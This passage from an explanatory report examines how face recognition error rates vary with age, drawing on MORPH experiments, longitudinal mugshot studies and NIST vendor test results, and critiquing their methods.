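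For VGGFace2, the middle-aged set worked best and the old faces worked worst. For ArcFace, the old faces worked best. After training on them, it missed 0.7% of genuine pairs in the oldest group, compared with 4.9% after training on young faces. The miss rate for the youngest group fell by less, from 1.6% to 0.6%. The results for the two groups of men also tend to favor training on old faces. Across both matchers and all three samples, fine-tuning on old faces gave the best results for people over 50 in four of six comparisons. In five of the six, it also gave the smallest gap between the best and worst age groups. This is better evidence for the value of training on older faces than the abstract suggests.

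The researchers also combined the three sets into age-balanced collections. They fine-tuned both matchers on these, and trained new versions of both from scratch.

| Matcher | Balanced training | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2 | fine-tuned, MS-Celeb-1M images | 95.84% | 93.23% | 89.00% |
| VGGFace2 | from scratch, MS-Celeb-1M images | 77.01% | 75.53% | 69.05% |
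| VGGFace2 | from scratch, VGGFace2 images | 71.21% | 70.99% | 67.85% |
| ArcFace | fine-tuned, VGGFace2 images | 98.27% | 98.56% | 97.16% |
| ArcFace | from scratch, VGGFace2 images | 95.82% | 96.72% | 95.02% |
| ArcFace | from scratch, MS-Celeb-1M images | 98.85% | 99.21% | 99.27% |

The oldest group had the lowest true positive rate in five of these six cases. In the sixth it had the highest rate, but its d-prime was the lowest, at 6.9 compared with 7.1 for the youngest group and 7.4 for the middle one. Albiero and colleagues conclude that balanced training data is not a simple solution and that developers need better loss functions.

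The experiments support the first half of that conclusion only weakly. The age-balanced collections had about 0.9 or 1.0 million images each, while the original VGGFace2 matcher was trained on 3.1 million and ArcFace on 5.8 million. The new versions therefore differ from the originals in both the balance of ages and the amount of data. The paper does not separate these effects by testing a network trained on an equally small collection with the usual mix of ages.

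Balance may have narrowed VGGFace2's gap, depending on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 6.4 to 8.0 in the version trained from scratch on MS-Celeb-1M images. But that version missed 23% of the youngest group's pairs, and differences in percentage points tend to look larger when errors are common. If the genuine scores are assumed to be normally distributed, the gap measured in their standard deviations shrank from 0.56 to 0.24 in that version and to 0.10 in the version trained on VGGFace2 images. The smaller gaps could be a benefit of balance, or they could have arisen because the networks performed poorly on every age group.

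The point about loss functions has better support than the paper gives it. When both matchers were trained from scratch on the same balanced set of MS-Celeb-1M images, VGGFace2 missed 31% of the oldest group's genuine pairs and ArcFace missed 0.7%. The difference can't come from the training images, but part of it may come from ArcFace's greater depth, since the two matchers differed in network size as well as loss function.

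Training data can matter in extreme cases. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019), Nagpal, Singh and colleagues trained small networks on one group of people at a time. At an FMR of 1 in 100, a network trained only on white faces recognised 79.2% of genuine pairs of white people, while one trained only on Black faces from MORPH recognised 28.9%. The drop was much smaller on a different collection, at about 22%, so some of the effect came from differences between the photo collections. They report that networks also did better on the age group they were trained on, and that networks trained on large mixed collections still had an age bias, although the oldest of the three age groups started at 33.

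A network trained on no older faces is very different from one trained on several hundred thousand. Kotwal and Marcel conclude from the wider research, most of it on race and sex, that badly unbalanced training data contributes to unequal accuracy but is not the only cause, and that balancing the data does not fully solve the problem. The MORPH results fit that view. They do not rule out a shortage of older faces in the training data as one cause of the higher impostor scores of people over 50, and the ArcFace fine-tuning result suggests that training on more older faces could help.

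### Newer matchers on MORPH

No study from 2021 to 2026 appears to repeat this comparison of age groups on MORPH with newer matchers. Researchers have kept using the dataset, but for other questions. The later MORPH studies that Kotwal and Marcel list deal with race, sex, brightness, hairstyles and facial hair. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) tested three newer matchers, including a version of ArcFace with different training data, on a larger selection of more than 127,000 MORPH images, divided by race and sex. *Face Recognition In Children* (2022) used MORPH as an adult comparison for photographs of children. Its best matcher, a variant of ArcFace, recognised 98.9% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

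The closest thing to a follow-up is a small study by Yao, Farooq and colleagues (2023), *Will your Doorbell Camera still recognize you as you grow old?* They took photographs of people aged 20 to 30 from MORPH and another dataset, and used an image generator to make versions of the faces at ages from 20 to 80. They then replaced one photograph in each pair with an artificially aged one and compared the pairs with ArcFace. An age gap of up to 20 years made little difference, but much longer gaps lowered genuine scores considerably. Impostor scores hardly changed. This does not contradict Albiero and colleagues, because each pair included a real photograph of someone aged 20 to 30, so the study never compared two older strangers.

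Kotwal and Marcel describe the evidence on age as inconsistent, with no clear consensus. They also interpret the MORPH experiments as showing no consistent relation between accuracy and age. This conclusion is milder than the one in the MORPH paper's abstract, but it fits the difference between ArcFace and the other two networks.

Recent evidence from another dataset supports the finding about false matches. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used 65,351 adult faces from FairFace, a racially balanced collection, to test a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. With one threshold for everyone, the average FMR across the groups was 1 in 1,000, and people aged 50 and over had 2.6 times that rate. He compared people only with others of the same race and sex, but apparently not of the same age, which should if anything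 have made older people easier to tell apart from the others. The ages in FairFace are guesses by the people who labelled the images. The collection also does not record who is in each picture, so Geradts could not measure false non-matches.

Researchers can now properly repeat the experiments on MORPH with far more people. UNCW's *MORPH* page offers MORPH 5, which has over 521,000 images of more than 106,000 people aged 18 to 89. If people over 50 make up the same share as in the 2020 experiments, it includes more than 8,000 of them. That would be enough to test matchers like ArcFace at much stricter thresholds, and perhaps to analyse older women separately.

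## Studies that follow the same people over years

Longitudinal studies match each person's first photograph against several later ones, so they can show how one person's match scores change, which comparisons between age groups can't. The largest found that scores fall steadily as the time between photographs increases. The person's age in the first photograph made much less difference, at least up to about 60. These studies analysed only pairs of photographs of the same person, so they can't test the MORPH finding that pairs of older strangers get higher scores.

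### Why each person needs a separate line

Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University published a large longitudinal study in 2015 and an extended version in 2018. Best-Rowden's 2016 dissertation, *Face Recognition: Role of Aging and Quality Covariates*, describes the method in detail.

The dissertation uses six people from Florida to show why the method is necessary. Best-Rowden plotted their match scores against their ages in the later photographs. A single line fitted to all the points was much flatter than the lines fitted to each person's points. Each person's scores start high and fall as their first photograph gets older, so a 40-year-old who has just entered the data scores higher than one whose first photograph is 15 years old. A single line averages their scores because they are the same age, which hides most of the decline.

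The main dataset contains 147,784 police photographs of 18,007 people, taken from 1994 to 2010. They come from Pinellas County, as did the photographs in Klare and colleagues' study. Each person had at least five photographs, taken at least a month apart and spanning at least five years. The average was eight photographs over 8.5 years, and the longest span was 16 years. Best-Rowden removed 134 records after a quick check found that they mixed up different people.

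A second law enforcement agency's data covered 31,852 photographs of 5,636 people over at most eight years. For privacy reasons, NIST supplied the match scores and the subjects' ages but not the photographs.

Best-Rowden also tried to use visa photographs from the US State Department, which would have added people with no arrest record. About 5% of the genuine photographs were duplicates, because applicants had sent in the same picture again when they renewed their visas. These people would seem not to have aged between applications.

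### The multilevel model

Each person's earliest photograph serves as the enrolment photograph, and the matcher compares every later photograph with it. The researchers standardise the scores by subtracting the average genuine score and dividing by the standard deviation of all genuine scores. A score of −1 is therefore one standard deviation below average. The model is:

y_ij = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t_ij + e_ij

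- y_ij is the standardised score for person i's j-th later photograph.
- t_ij is the elapsed time in years since the enrolment photograph.
- β₀ and β₁ are the population's average intercept (the score at zero elapsed time) and average slope (the change in score per year).
- b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are the amounts by which person i's intercept and slope differ from those averages.
- e_ij is the remaining variation, such as the effect of lighting or a new hairstyle on one photograph.

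The model is called multilevel because one level describes how a person's scores vary between photographs and another describes how people differ from each other. It works even when people have different numbers of photographs taken at irregular intervals, which is unavoidable with arrest records.

For the Florida photographs and a commercial matcher, Best-Rowden estimated an average intercept of 0.67 and an average slope of −0.136, so the average person's score falls by about 1.4 standard deviations in ten years. The slope differs between people, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.05, so roughly 95% of people lose between 0.3 and 2.4 standard deviations in ten years.

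Scores also vary from one photograph to the next. This variation, e_ij, has a standard deviation of 0.63, which is as much as the average person's score falls in 4.6 years. A single low score is therefore weak evidence of how someone has aged.

The model assumes normally distributed errors, but the Florida data had too many extreme values, probably from photographs that were poor or labelled as the wrong person. Best-Rowden therefore drew 1,000 random samples of people from the dataset, with replacement, and fitted the model to each one. The spread of the estimates measures their uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution.

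### How long a photograph remains usable

*Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) repeated the analysis with newer software. The researchers used the same Florida photographs and added 82,450 Michigan State Police photographs of 9,572 people, taken from 2002 to 2015. Matcher A was a new version of the commercial product that Best-Rowden had tested. Matcher B, from another company, used a deep neural network. The researchers tested Matcher B only on the Michigan photographs because its developer had trained it on the Florida ones.

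The table shows how fast the average person's score fell, in standard deviations, and for how many years 99% of people still scored above the threshold that gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000.

| Matcher and photographs | Fall per year | Years for 99% of people | Years, assuming average image quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Florida | 0.143 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| A, Michigan | 0.108 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
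| B, Michigan | 0.104 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The abstract reports the more favourable figures, 10.5 years for matcher A and 8.5 years for matcher B. Matcher B's scores depended more on image quality than matcher A's did, and its 8.5 years applies to photographs of average quality. Without that adjustment, the figure is only 5.5 years. The adjusted figure better estimates the effect of ageing alone, while the unadjusted one is closer to what a police force with the same photographs would experience.

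Matcher B had the slowest average decline, but its scores stayed above the threshold for the fewest years. The number of years also depends on how far above the threshold scores start and how much people differ in their starting levels and slopes. On the Florida photographs, the variance of people's starting levels was more than twice as large for matcher B as for matcher A, so more people began close to the threshold.

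The same reasoning explains why matcher A had improved. Deb and colleagues say the earlier version lasted 6.5 years on the Florida photographs and the new one 10.5. Scores fell slightly faster with the new version, by 0.143 standard deviations a year instead of 0.136. But genuine scores were higher, and the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 had dropped from 0.53 to 0.49 on the matcher's own scale, so scores could fall further before causing an error.

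The 6.5-year figure may be a mistake. In its results, the dissertation gives 5.5 years for the Florida photographs and 6.5 for the second agency's, but it swaps them in its conclusions. The estimated coefficients for Florida imply about 5.5 years. Both figures are well short of the ten years an adult's US passport is valid.

"99% of people" refers to people's trend lines, not to individual attempts, whose scores scatter widely around those lines. Across all gaps in the Florida data, the earlier version of matcher A missed 5.0% of genuine pairs at the same FMR. The 99% limit is a cautious estimate for the trend lines, though, because it is based on a region that contains 99% of the combinations of intercept and slope, and most of the combinations outside that region do not put a person below the threshold. If intercepts and slopes are normally distributed, it would take nearly eight years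 for 1% of the earlier version's lines to fall below the threshold.

These limits in years are now mostly of historical interest. The *NIST Symposium* slides by Grother and colleagues show the FNMR of one company's algorithms falling from 28% in 2017 to less than 0.2% in 2023, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. A modern matcher probably stays accurate over a much longer gap between photos. The findings about aging itself are less likely to be out of date, since faces still change and people still differ in how quickly they do.

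### Whether age at enrolment makes a difference

Deb and colleagues define age at enrolment as a variable, but none of their three models uses it. Best-Rowden's dissertation uses it to test two ideas from earlier research, that older people are easier to recognise and that younger people's faces change faster. If both were true, people who were older at enrolment would have higher intercepts and flatter slopes.

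To test this, Best-Rowden let the average intercept and slope depend on age at enrolment, A:

average score = β₀ + β₂A + β₃A² + (β₁ + β₄A) × t

The coefficients β₂ and β₃ describe how the starting level varies with age. The squared term allows scores to be highest in the middle of the age range. The coefficient β₄ describes how much the yearly decline changes with each additional year of age at enrolment.

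In the Florida data, β₄ was zero to four decimal places (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0002). A 30-year difference in age at enrolment would therefore change the slope by at most about 0.006 standard deviations a year, compared with an average decline of 0.137. This is good evidence that, for this matcher and these people, a photograph taken at 50 went out of date about as quickly as one taken at 20.

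Age at enrollment had only a small effect on the starting level. Scores were highest for people who enrolled between their mid-twenties and about 40. According to Best-Rowden, the difference between enrolling at 20 and at 30 was equivalent to seven months of elapsed time, and between 20 and 50 it was equivalent to five months. Adding age to the model reduced the unexplained variation in people's starting levels by only 0.4%. Sex had a much larger effect. Men's scores started about 0.40 standard deviations above women's, equivalent to almost three years of elapsed time.

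The second agency's data, with a different matcher, gave a somewhat different result. Scores fell by 0.178 standard deviations a year for people who enrolled at 20 and by 0.149 for those who enrolled at 50. The dissertation describes the decline as steeper for older people, but by these figures it was slower. The figures support the idea that younger faces change faster, although the two rates differ by only about a sixth.

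The starting level in these data was highest for people who enrolled at around 30. Based on the rounded coefficients, someone who enrolled at 50 started about 0.2 standard deviations below someone who enrolled at 20 but caught up after seven or eight years. The data cover at most eight years, so neither age had a lasting advantage in that time.

Neither dataset shows that older people are generally easier to recognise or that their photographs go out of date faster. The MORPH experiments suggested a modest disadvantage for older people, since the oldest group generally had the lowest genuine scores for the same elapsed time. The second agency's lower starting levels for 50-year-olds are consistent with this, but the effect in the Florida data is very small.

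Only the test of the slope is fully longitudinal. It measures how quickly each person's scores fall and compares the rates. The test of the starting level compares different people who enrolled at different ages, so it has the same weakness as a comparison of age groups. In the Florida data, a person who enrolled at 50 was born between 1944 and 1955, while someone who enrolled at 20 was born between 1974 and 1985.

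The results are also limited evidence about old age. The average person in the Florida data was in their early thirties, and Best-Rowden's charts of the fitted trends stop at an enrolment age of 60. A curve fitted mainly to people between 20 and 50 could miss a sharp drop at 70. The model also describes average scores, while errors come from the lowest ones. If illness drastically changed a few older people's faces, for example, the FNMR for their age group could rise substantially while the group's average score barely changed.

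### NIST's results over longer gaps

NIST has many more photographs than the university researchers, and some of its tests cover longer gaps. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on verification, introduced a set of mugshots covering 17 years, partly to measure ageing better. The new set also had fewer identity label errors, which lowered the measured FNMRs. Longitudinal studies depend heavily on correct labels, because a photograph filed under the wrong person looks like a complete change in that person's face.

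Elapsed time affects searches in the same way as verification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, found that algorithms missed more people as the time between photographs increased. An earlier NIST report in that series (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. It also found that, for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score so low that it could equally have come from a stranger. A detective reviewing a list of candidates may still find the right person, but an automatic system with a strict threshold would report no match.

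The search errors in the *NIST Symposium* slides are NIST's most useful results for separating the effect of a person's age from the effect of the time between photographs. The gallery held photographs of 1.6 million air travellers entering the US, with equal numbers of men and women and a balanced mix of ages. The 3.8 million searches were balanced by sex, age group and time between photographs, which ranged from 10 to 15 years, so older people's reference photographs were no older than anyone else's.

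Misses rose slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrollment. They were highest for people who enrolled as teenagers, whose faces change a great deal in ten years, and lowest for those who enrolled between 30 and 60. After the same number of years, people who enrolled after 60 were missed more often than those who enrolled in middle age. Some algorithms did much better than others.

This is consistent with the small age effects in Best-Rowden's study. NIST's test has longer time gaps and a balanced sample with more older people, and it counts misses instead of averaging scores. But each age group in NIST's test contains different people, so differences between generations or in photograph quality could still affect the results. The test also covers searches, not verification.

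In a talk in June 2026, Grother listed the main remaining causes of missed matches as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. Ageing here means that the photograph is old, and the list does not include older adults as a group. He also said that a search with a recent leading algorithm would always succeed under certain conditions, including that the stored photograph was "not more than X years old", but he did not give a value for X.

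He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Searching with a photograph from 2021 returned the portrait in first place with a high score, despite the 17-year gap. This is one example, and people's slopes vary, but the gap is well beyond the limits that Deb and colleagues estimated in 2017 for 99% of people.

### Differences that can look like an effect of age

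Older people could seem harder to recognise if their reference photographs were older. Deb and colleagues estimate that genuine scores for the Florida photographs fall by 0.143 standard deviations for each year between photographs. Suppose this rate is the same for everyone, and the average gap is two years for a young group and five years for an older one. The older group's genuine scores will then be lower by 3 × 0.143 = 0.43 standard deviations.

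A difference of 0.43 is enough to change the error rates considerably. In the invented example from the start of the report, genuine scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 3.72 gives an FNMR of 1.1%. Lowering the average to 5.57 raises the FNMR to 3.2%. A researcher who did not check the dates might conclude that the matcher fails to match older people three times as often. The difference is also several times larger than those Best-Rowden found between people who enrolled at 20 and at 50 in the Florida data.

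The same error can also hide a real disadvantage for older people. This could happen if the younger people in a set of police records have reference photographs taken longer ago, perhaps because the police first arrested them as teenagers.

Researchers can correct for elapsed time by comparing pairs of photos taken a similar time apart, as Albiero and colleagues did with MORPH. They can also easily account for sex and race when the records are accurate and every group is large enough. Birth cohort is harder to account for because a comparison made at a single point in time cannot separate the effect of being 60 from the effect of being born in the 1940s. Everyone over 50 in MORPH's main release was born before 1958, and those people may have smoked more or spent more time in the sun than younger generations will have by the same age.

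Following individuals removes much of this uncertainty, because a person's birth year is the same in every photograph and so can't explain why that person's scores fall. But cameras change over the years. In the Florida data, the average distance between the eyes was about 100 pixels until 2002 and about 120 from 2003, probably because the police began to follow imaging standards. Best-Rowden found that scores declined significantly more slowly after 2003. The photographs taken furthest apart in time usually came from different periods, so the estimated rate of decline reflects changes in both faces and cameras.

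| Possible source of error | Comparing age groups | Following individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth cohort | Mixed up with age | Can't explain a person's own decline |
| Sex and race | Need separate analysis or balanced groups | Can't explain a person's own decline |
| Elapsed time | Can differ between groups | Measured directly |
| Changes in cameras | Can differ between groups | Mixed up with elapsed time |
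| Who is in the data | Anyone with two usable photographs | Only people with photographs over many years |

Studies that group pairs of photographs by the time between them have a related weakness if they don't follow the same people throughout. Best-Rowden summarises a study by Klare and Jain that used 200,000 Florida mugshots of 64,000 people. At an FMR of 1 in 100, the true positive rate was 96.3% for gaps of up to a year, 94.3% for one to five years, 88.6% for five to ten years and 80.5% for longer gaps. Accuracy surely does fall as the gap grows, but people whom the police photographed twice within a year may differ from those photographed more than ten years apart. The multilevel model avoids this problem by estimating the decline from each person's own series of photographs.

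### Why MORPH does not support this kind of study

Most people's photographs in MORPH were taken close together in time, although Ricanek and Tesafaye called it a "longitudinal image database" in the title of their 2006 paper. In the largest version available when Best-Rowden was writing, only 317 of 20,569 people (1.5%) had at least five images taken over at least five years. The Florida dataset had 18,007 such people.

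Short series contain little information about ageing. At the rate Best-Rowden estimated for Florida, the average score falls by about 0.07 standard deviations in six months, while differences between photographs have a standard deviation of 0.63. A line fitted to a few pictures taken over six months would mainly reflect lighting, expression and hairstyle. With enough people these differences would average out, but the result would still describe changes over months, not decades. Using only the 317 people with longer series would leave very few over 50.

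Researchers have therefore grouped MORPH's pairs and compared the groups. Best-Rowden describes a study by Otto and colleagues in which the true positive rate, at an FMR of 1 in 100, was 97% for pairs with gaps of up to one year and 95% for pairs with gaps of one to five years. Such analyses, including Albiero and colleagues', can show that scores are lower for longer gaps or older subjects, but they do not estimate how quickly an individual's scores decline.

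MORPH 5 may allow a longitudinal analysis. If 1.5% of its 106,000 people also have five images over five years, about 1,600 people would qualify. That might be enough to estimate an average slope, but probably not a separate slope for people over 60.

### Repeat arrests and missing impostor pairs

The Florida and Michigan data contain long series of photos only because police arrested the same people repeatedly. The people in the Florida data were 83% men, with an average age of 31, and those in the Michigan data were 88% men, with an average age of 33. Drug use, heavy drinking and injuries may have aged some of their faces faster than usual. Best-Rowden argues that these people are probably outliers and should not affect the overall trend much. That is reasonable if only a small share of them aged unusually fast. If such problems were common among people with five or more arrests, they would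 make the average slope steeper, and the published limits in years would be too short for ordinary passport holders.

The older people in these datasets are especially unusual, since few people still have regular encounters with the police in their sixties. The data do not show whether their faces change the same way as other people's at that age.

The lack of results on false matches is a more serious gap. Deb and colleagues computed 11.1 billion impostor scores for the Florida photographs and 4.1 billion for the Michigan ones, but they used them only to set thresholds that applied to everyone, and did not examine whether the scores depended on the ages of the two people. Their results therefore don't rule out that a matcher could reliably recognise a 65-year-old from a photograph taken ten years earlier and still confuse that person with other 65-year-olds.

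Best-Rowden recognised this gap in 2016 and suggested applying the same kind of model to impostor pairs, for instance by following two strangers of similar age through their photographs to see whether the score between them rises as they get older. Best-Rowden expected younger people to be more likely to match each other falsely, because they have not yet developed distinctive wrinkles and spots. Albiero and colleagues later found the opposite for three neural networks on MORPH. But those experiments compared different people at different ages, so they can't show whether the score between two particular strangers rises as they age.

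## Government benchmark results by age group

In NIST's 2019 study, most algorithms falsely matched photographs of different people more often when those people were older. Women over 65 usually had the highest false match rate (FMR) of any adults from their country. This agrees with the MORPH experiments, though NIST tested many more people and used one threshold for everyone. False non-matches were sometimes more common among younger people and sometimes among older people, depending on the photographs, the country and the algorithm. NIST still publishes a comparison of FMRs by age, but its current summary of false non-match rates (FNMRs) omits age.

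### The photographs and the thresholds

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI provided the photographs from databases in everyday use, according to NIST's announcement of the study. The photographs came from four collections, each of which provides different evidence about age.

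| Collection | Type of photograph | Results by age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration applications | Good-quality portraits | FMR for five age groups from 12 to 99 |
| Visa applications | Good-quality portraits | FMR for 14 age groups, starting with infants |
| Border crossings | Hurried photographs, often with poor light or pose | FNMR for people up to 45 and over 45 |
| US police mugshots | Good-quality portraits | A written finding about FNMR, with charts only by race and sex |

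The main test of false matches ran 126 verification algorithms on the immigration portraits, which show 696,288 people from 24 countries. The researchers chose countries with little long-distance immigration, so that country of birth would be a rough guide to ethnic origin. Because the portraits were good quality, blur is unlikely to explain differences in the FMR.

The researchers set a single threshold for each algorithm, using 93 million random pairs of mugshots from a different collection, so that the FMR for those pairs was 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. The results by age come from pairs of people from the same country and usually of the same sex, who look more alike than random pairs. Most of the rates below are therefore well above 1 in 33,000, even for young adults.

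### How to read a cross-age heat map

A cross-age heat map is a coloured grid of false match rates, with one person's age group along the bottom and the other's up the side. NIST's *Cross-age false match rates with application photos* (2019) has a page of these grids for each algorithm, covering six countries from different parts of the world.

The number in each cell is the base-10 logarithm of the FMR. A value of −4 means 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, −3 means 1 in 1,000, and an increase of 0.3 roughly doubles the FMR. NIST prints any value below −6 (1 in a million) as −6.

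The table below shows results for Polish women from imperial_002, an Imperial College London algorithm that Grother and colleagues describe as one of the more accurate. The original grid has two nearly identical values for each pair of different age groups, because either group can supply the first photograph. The table shows their average, rounded to one decimal place.

| | 12–20 | 20–35 | 35–50 | 50–65 | 65–99 |
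| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12–20 | −4.1 | | | | |
| 20–35 | −4.6 | −4.4 | | | |
| 35–50 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −4.1 | | |
| 50–65 | −6.0 | −5.5 | −4.3 | −3.6 | |
| 65–99 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −3.0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows pairs of women in the same age group. Removing the minus sign from a value and raising 10 to the result gives N in "1 in N". The unrounded value for women over 65 is −3.02, so the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 1,050 pairs (10^3.02 ≈ 1,050).

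| Both women's age group | Value in the grid | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–20 | −4.10 | 1 in 12,600 |
| 20–35 | −4.37 | 1 in 23,400 |
| 35–50 | −4.12 | 1 in 13,200 |
| 50–65 | −3.56 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 65–99 | −3.02 | 1 in 1,050 |

At the same threshold, two Polish women over 65 were 22 times as likely to be falsely matched as two aged 20 to 35. Teenagers also had a higher false match rate than young adults, but it was less than twice as high.

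The false match rate usually falls as the age gap between the two people grows. Photos of women over 65 falsely matched photos of women aged 35 to 50 in about 1 in 105,000 comparisons.

The older age groups are the exception. Women aged 50 to 65 matched women over 65 about once in 3,200 comparisons, slightly more often than they matched each other. The results are almost the same in the Indian and Chinese grids for this algorithm. This fits Albiero and colleagues' finding that a wider age difference did not lower impostor scores among people over 50 in MORPH.

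### The increase in other countries

The same algorithm had a higher false match rate among older people in all six countries. These rates are for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country.

| Country of birth | Women 20–35 | Women over 65 | Increase | Men 20–35 | Men over 65 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 1 in 23,400 | 1 in 1,050 | 22 times | 1 in 32,400 | 1 in 11,000 | 3.0 times |
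| Mexico | 1 in 1,410 | 1 in 170 | 8.5 times | 1 in 1,580 | 1 in 690 | 2.3 times |
| India | 1 in 1,510 | 1 in 91 | 17 times | 1 in 4,270 | 1 in 1,100 | 3.9 times |
| Kenya | 1 in 1,020 | 1 in 74 | 14 times | 1 in 3,240 | 1 in 550 | 5.9 times |
| Nigeria | 1 in 1,550 | 1 in 72 | 21 times | 1 in 3,980 | 1 in 410 | 9.8 times |
| China | 1 in 790 | 1 in 30 | 27 times | 1 in 910 | 1 in 190 | 4.9 times |

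The increase was larger for women in every country. Rates also differed so much between countries that Polish women over 65 had roughly the same FMR as Kenyan women aged 20 to 35.

Grother and colleagues also give this algorithm's rates for all 24 countries. Women over 65 had the highest FMR among women in every country. Men over 65 had the highest rate among males in 20 countries, and in the other four (India, Kenya, Poland and Russia) males aged 12 to 20 did. On average across the 24 countries, the FMR for women over 65 was about 16 times the rate for women aged 20 to 35, and for men it was nearly five times. These averages are geometric means, which suit ratios because one very large value affects them less.

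The algorithm also falsely matched men with women more often when both were old. It falsely matched a Chinese man and a Chinese woman in 1 of 15,000 comparisons when both were aged 20 to 35, but in 1 of 590 when both were over 65. The rate for the older pairs was higher than the rate for two Chinese women aged 20 to 35.

Grother and colleagues liken a hundredfold increase in the FMR to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. By that analogy, a 16-fold increase is like removing slightly more than one digit. The comparison applies to impostors who share their victim's sex, country and age group.

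### The age at which false matches start to rise

The visa photographs are better for finding where the increase begins, because Grother and colleagues divided them into 14 age groups instead of five broad ones. The table shows imperial_002's results for pairs of the same sex and world region. These rates are not directly comparable with those above because the threshold was looser, with an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000 for random visa pairs. I have merged neighbouring groups that had the same rate.

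| Both people's age | FMR |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 4 | 1 in 40 |
| 4–10 | 1 in 80 |
| 10–16 | 1 in 250 |
| 16–20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20–24 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 24–36 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 36–48 | 1 in 800 |
| 48–56 | 1 in 300 |
| 56–64 | 1 in 200 |
| 64–72 | 1 in 130 |
| Over 72 | 1 in 100 |

The rate hardly changed between the early twenties and the late forties. It then rose steadily, and was about eight times as high for people over 72 as for those aged 36 to 48. On MORPH, VGGFace2 and FaceNet also became less accurate after about age 50, so the decline begins at roughly the same age in both sources.

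The width of the age groups can't explain the rise. Most groups for younger adults span four years and those from 40 to 72 span eight, which should if anything lower the rate for older people. The mix of countries within a region might differ between age groups, but the rate rises similarly within single countries in the immigration portraits.

Young children had an even higher false match rate (FMR) than the oldest adults. The FMR was lowest in early adulthood and middle age, so it follows a U-shape over a lifetime.

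### Differences between algorithms

Grother and colleagues report that false match rates (FMRs) are consistently higher for children and the elderly across countries, datasets and algorithms, though the size of the increase varies. The variation is large. The table compares imperial_002 with three algorithms from the start of NIST's alphabetical annex. Each figure is the FMR for people over 65 divided by the FMR for people aged 20 to 35, given as a geometric mean over the six countries.

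| Algorithm | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imperial College (imperial_002) | 17 | 4.4 |
| 3Divi (3divi_003) | 10 | 3.8 |
| Alchera (alchera_000) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Adera (adera_001) | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1 means the two age groups had equal rates. The figures for Adera exclude China, where its rates were 1 in a million or lower at every age.

False matches usually become more common with age among women, but Adera's algorithm is an exception. It falsely matched 1 in 370 pairs of Indian women aged 20 to 35, but only 1 in 1,000 pairs over 65. The Imperial College algorithm's rate for the same groups rose from 1 in 1,510 to 1 in 91. Adera's result shows that a large increase with age is not inevitable, but these figures don't show whether its algorithm also rejected more genuine pairs of older women to achieve the low rate.

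Four algorithms out of 126 are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that an average "age effect" would be of little use to someone who has bought one particular product. Grother and colleagues refuse to average over algorithms for this reason, and compare doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

NIST ran the algorithms as developers submitted them and did not retrain any, so the study can't show whether a shortage of older faces in the training data causes the increase.

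### False non-matches in mugshots and border photographs

For mugshots, Grother and colleagues report that FNMRs were often higher in younger people, but with many exceptions, and that the results don't support universal statements about age. Most of the studies from before neural networks found the same pattern, as did NIST's own results from 2002 and 2017. But the study's mugshot charts break down results only by race and sex, so it's hard to judge how large the age difference was or how many algorithms showed it.

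The differences between age groups may also reflect differences in the time between photographs, which the researchers warn might explain the differences they found between races.

The border test compared a good portrait from an immigration application with a photograph taken at the border. Officers had little time, and many of the pictures had low contrast, a badly cropped face or a head turned away from the camera. The researchers summarised results for the 52 most accurate algorithms, each set to an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and split people into two age groups, up to 45 and over 45.

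The researchers state in their summary that false non-matches were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, and that this effect was stronger in older people. But in the detailed results, under the heading "No clear patterns by age and sex", they write that the differences between the two age groups were often small and varied by country and algorithm.

These statements are compatible if the extra errors among older Africans and Caribbeans were small, or came from only some of the algorithms. The most accurate algorithm in this test, from VisionLabs, missed fewer than 1% of genuine pairs in almost every group. The exceptions were Liberian and Somali women aged 45 or under, for whom it missed less than 1.4%. Its highest error rates were therefore among some younger women, even though they came from a region where older people supposedly did worse.

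Photography probably accounts for some of the regional difference. In the border pictures, bright backgrounds often left dark-skinned faces underexposed. The mugshots did not have this problem, and Black people had the lowest FNMRs in that set. Photography could also produce an age difference if older travellers posed differently or stood at a different height relative to the camera, but NIST had not analysed this.

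Across all the demographic groups in the study, false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3, while false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. When both photographs were good, false non-matches were so rare that differences between groups were difficult to measure.

Grother and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates for every group at the same threshold, but their own results on age don't fully do this. They report false match results for five age groups, using pairs of good portraits, and false non-match results for only two, using portraits paired with border photographs. The thresholds for imperial_002 were very close, at 1.381 and 1.386. However, because one of the two groups includes everyone aged 46 and over, the results don't show whether the algorithm rejected 75-year-olds more often than 50-year-olds.

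### What the false match rates imply for searches

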